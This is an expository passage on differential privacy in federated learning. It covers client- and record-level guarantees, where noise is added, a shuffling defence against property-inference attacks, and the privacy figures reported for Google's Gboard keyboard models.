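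Client-level differential privacy treats replacing a client's whole dataset as a single change. With ε = 1, an attacker who thinks two values of a property are equally likely can move from odds of 1 to 1 to at most 2.7 to 1 after seeing the update. The attacker is therefore right at most 73% of the time, apart from the small allowance δ. If the attacker starts with a 20% probability for the property, the odds can rise from 1 to 4 to at most 2.7 to 4, or about 40%. These limits hold for any attack method and any amount of shadow data.

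Some guarantees instead cover adding or removing a client. Exchanging a client's data for other data then counts as one removal and one addition, so ε doubles to 2 and the 73% becomes 88%.

Record-level noise can hinder property inference in practice even when its formal guarantee is weak. At ε = 6.46 per step, the guarantee for a property shared by 16 people is about ε = 103, yet the best attacker in Li and colleagues' test had an advantage of only 0.06. That result applies only to this attacker and these data, and the formal guarantee does not rule out a better attack. The AUC was still 0.70, and larger batches favour the attacker, as they do without noise.

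Li and colleagues also argue that fairly large values of ε are tolerable for protecting a single attribute. They built a worst-case census record, changed one of its 14 attributes and measured how well an attacker could detect the change in the noisy gradient. The measured ε was 17 to 19 times smaller than the theoretical ε, so a theoretical ε of 96.9 corresponded to a measured value between 5 and 6.

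The argument covers only one attribute of one person. At the same noise level, the attacker using principal components succeeded 94% of the time in inferring an attribute that 16 people shared. The measured ε is also only a lower bound, because a better attack could reveal more. The ε values that Li and colleagues report only indicate how much noise was added, because the formula behind them holds only for ε up to 1.

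### Who adds the noise

The method that reduces accuracy least is for the server to add the noise once, after summing the updates. This protects clients from anyone who sees the resulting model, but not from the server, which has the updates, or at least their exact sum, before it adds the noise.

If the clients don't trust the server, they must add noise to their updates before sending them. With local noise, each client adds enough to hide its own update. The random errors partly cancel in the average, but the average over N clients is still √N times noisier than if the server had added the noise once, which is 100 times noisier with 10,000 clients.

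*Private Computation Space* (2026), a study of federated learning in agriculture, compared noise added by secure hardware during summing with noise added locally. In one of its tasks, the hardware-added noise left a workable model. Models trained with local noise were worse than those each site trained alone, so the sites gained nothing by joining the federation.

With distributed noise, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum, which contains the full amount. The model is about as accurate as when the server adds the noise. However, each client's protection depends on the others, because any client that omits its share or discloses it to the server reduces the noise that hides everyone else.

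The number of clients matters as much as where the noise is added. Suppose the clipping limit C is 1, the noise multiplier is 1 and the model has a million weights. After averaging over N clients, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1/N, so the whole noise vector has a length of about 1,000/N. That is 0.15 with 6,500 clients and 33 with 30 clients. The average update can't be longer than 1, so with 30 clients the noise is at least 33 times as long as the update.

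This is why client-level differential privacy failed when Melis and colleagues tried it in 2019. They trained a gender classifier on face photographs with up to 30 participants, and it did not converge with any number they tried. They concluded that the method gives reasonable accuracy only with thousands of participants. A federation of five to ten hospitals is therefore more likely to get a usable model with a record-level guarantee, which does not cover properties that a hospital's patients share.

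Larger client datasets may slightly reduce the harm done by client-level noise. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) reports that the noise did less harm when each client had more records, though the experiments included an easy task, images of handwritten digits.

With enough devices, differential privacy can reduce accuracy only slightly. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation at Apple of training a model that chooses which app should answer a spoken request. With ε = 2 and 10,000 devices per round, accuracy was 0.852, compared with 0.856 for ordinary training on pooled data. With 1,000 devices it was 0.83, although that run made only a tenth as many passes over the data.

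Adding data to an existing model worked better when the devices trained only its top layer. This fits the calculation above, since training fewer weights means less total noise. The simulation used an average of one data point per user, so hiding a record was nearly the same as hiding a user. Real phones hold many records that share their owner's traits, so hiding one record is not the same as hiding the user.

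### Noisy updates from anonymous senders

A shuffler, like the one in the study by Riya and colleagues, is an intermediary that removes the senders' names from noisy updates. In theory, this lets clients add less local noise, because an observer doesn't know who sent which message.

In the simulation, 20 of 200 clients took part in each of 50 rounds. Most of the datasets contained electricity use, and in the household datasets each client represented one home. The first stage of the server's attack, which removed part of the noise, was essential. It raised the rate at which the server matched updates from the same client in different rounds from 18% to 76%. The table shows how often the server correctly inferred traits such as whether a home was active mainly by day or by night.

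| Client's ε per round | Noise only | Noise and shuffling | IntraShuffler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| Above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
| Above 4 | 81% | 72% | 36% |

Shuffling reduced the overall accuracy only from 78% to 69%. This failure is consistent with the theory of differential privacy, because an ε of 8 permits almost certain inference and the ε values apply to a single round. A client took part in about five rounds on average, so its total ε could reach 40 by simple addition.

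IntraShuffler, a defence proposed by Riya and colleagues, shuffles each weight's values separately among clients with similar ε, so the server never receives one client's whole update. The sum of each group's updates is unchanged. The model's prediction error was almost the same as with ordinary shuffling (0.424 against 0.423 in one test), and the attack's overall accuracy fell to 33%, which the researchers call close to random.

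That figure probably describes a static attacker. The server learned to remove noise and infer traits from gradients that had not been mixed weight by weight, and the study does not describe an attacker trained on mixed ones. The server also has each group's sum, so attacks that combine sums over many rounds remain possible if it can find out who took part. Clients also have to trust the shuffler, because if it works with the server, their only protection is the noise they added themselves.

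### What phone keyboards guarantee

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented deployment of differential privacy in federated learning. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) report client-level guarantees for more than 30 next-word models in at least 15 countries, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Xu and Zhang describe ε = 10 as reasonable for machine learning and ε = 1 as strong.

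The strongest guarantee was for Portuguese in Brazil, where more than 12,000 phones took part in each round and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds. In Spain, which has fewer users, ε fell from 8.9 in the first model to 5.37 and then 3.42 in later versions. The last improvement came only from a better way of correlating the noise between rounds. Because phones come online at irregular times, the operator can't make the random selection that many proofs require. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues used a method that instead limits how often each phone contributes.

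The server added the noise in these systems. Xu and Zhang report that only the Spanish model for Spain and the English model for the United States also used secure aggregation. The published ε therefore described users' protection from people who had the model, and users of the other languages had to trust Google with their individual updates. Daly and colleagues state that Google's earlier system also came to use distributed noise with secure aggregation. Phone owners could inspect the software on their own devices but could not check what the server did.

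The newer system, in which phones upload encrypted data to secure hardware, moves the noise into a program that outsiders can inspect. It also needs less noise, because the server has all the data before training starts and can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For one English model over 5,000 rounds, no phone contributed more than three times, compared with eight in the old system, so the same privacy guarantee required a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

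Daly and colleagues report privacy as ρ, a measure related to ε that adds up simply over rounds. ρ fell from 0.641 for the old production model to 0.215 for the new one. In a test with 3.5 million phones in each group, users' typing speed and the share of suggestions they changed stayed about the same. At the δ that Gboard uses, a standard conversion gives an ε of at most 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one.

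For client-level privacy, an ε of 4.7 would allow an attacker to guess correctly 99% of the time, but that ε has to cover very rare outputs that happen to be revealing. The limit on the attacker's average success rate is much tighter. If the attacker starts with even odds that a given phone's data went into training, ρ limits this rate to ½ + ½√(ρ/2), which is 78% for the old model and 66% for the new one.

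A client-level guarantee of this kind also covers the properties of one phone's data, such as its owner's home town or illness, but not what large groups of users have in common, since learning that is the purpose of training. The guarantee also applies per device, so someone who types on two phones counts as two clients.

The guarantee also depends on the secure hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses. The operator can see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. If the program also hid which uploads it used, the same noise would support a stronger guarantee, because an observer would no longer know when a given phone's data had been used.
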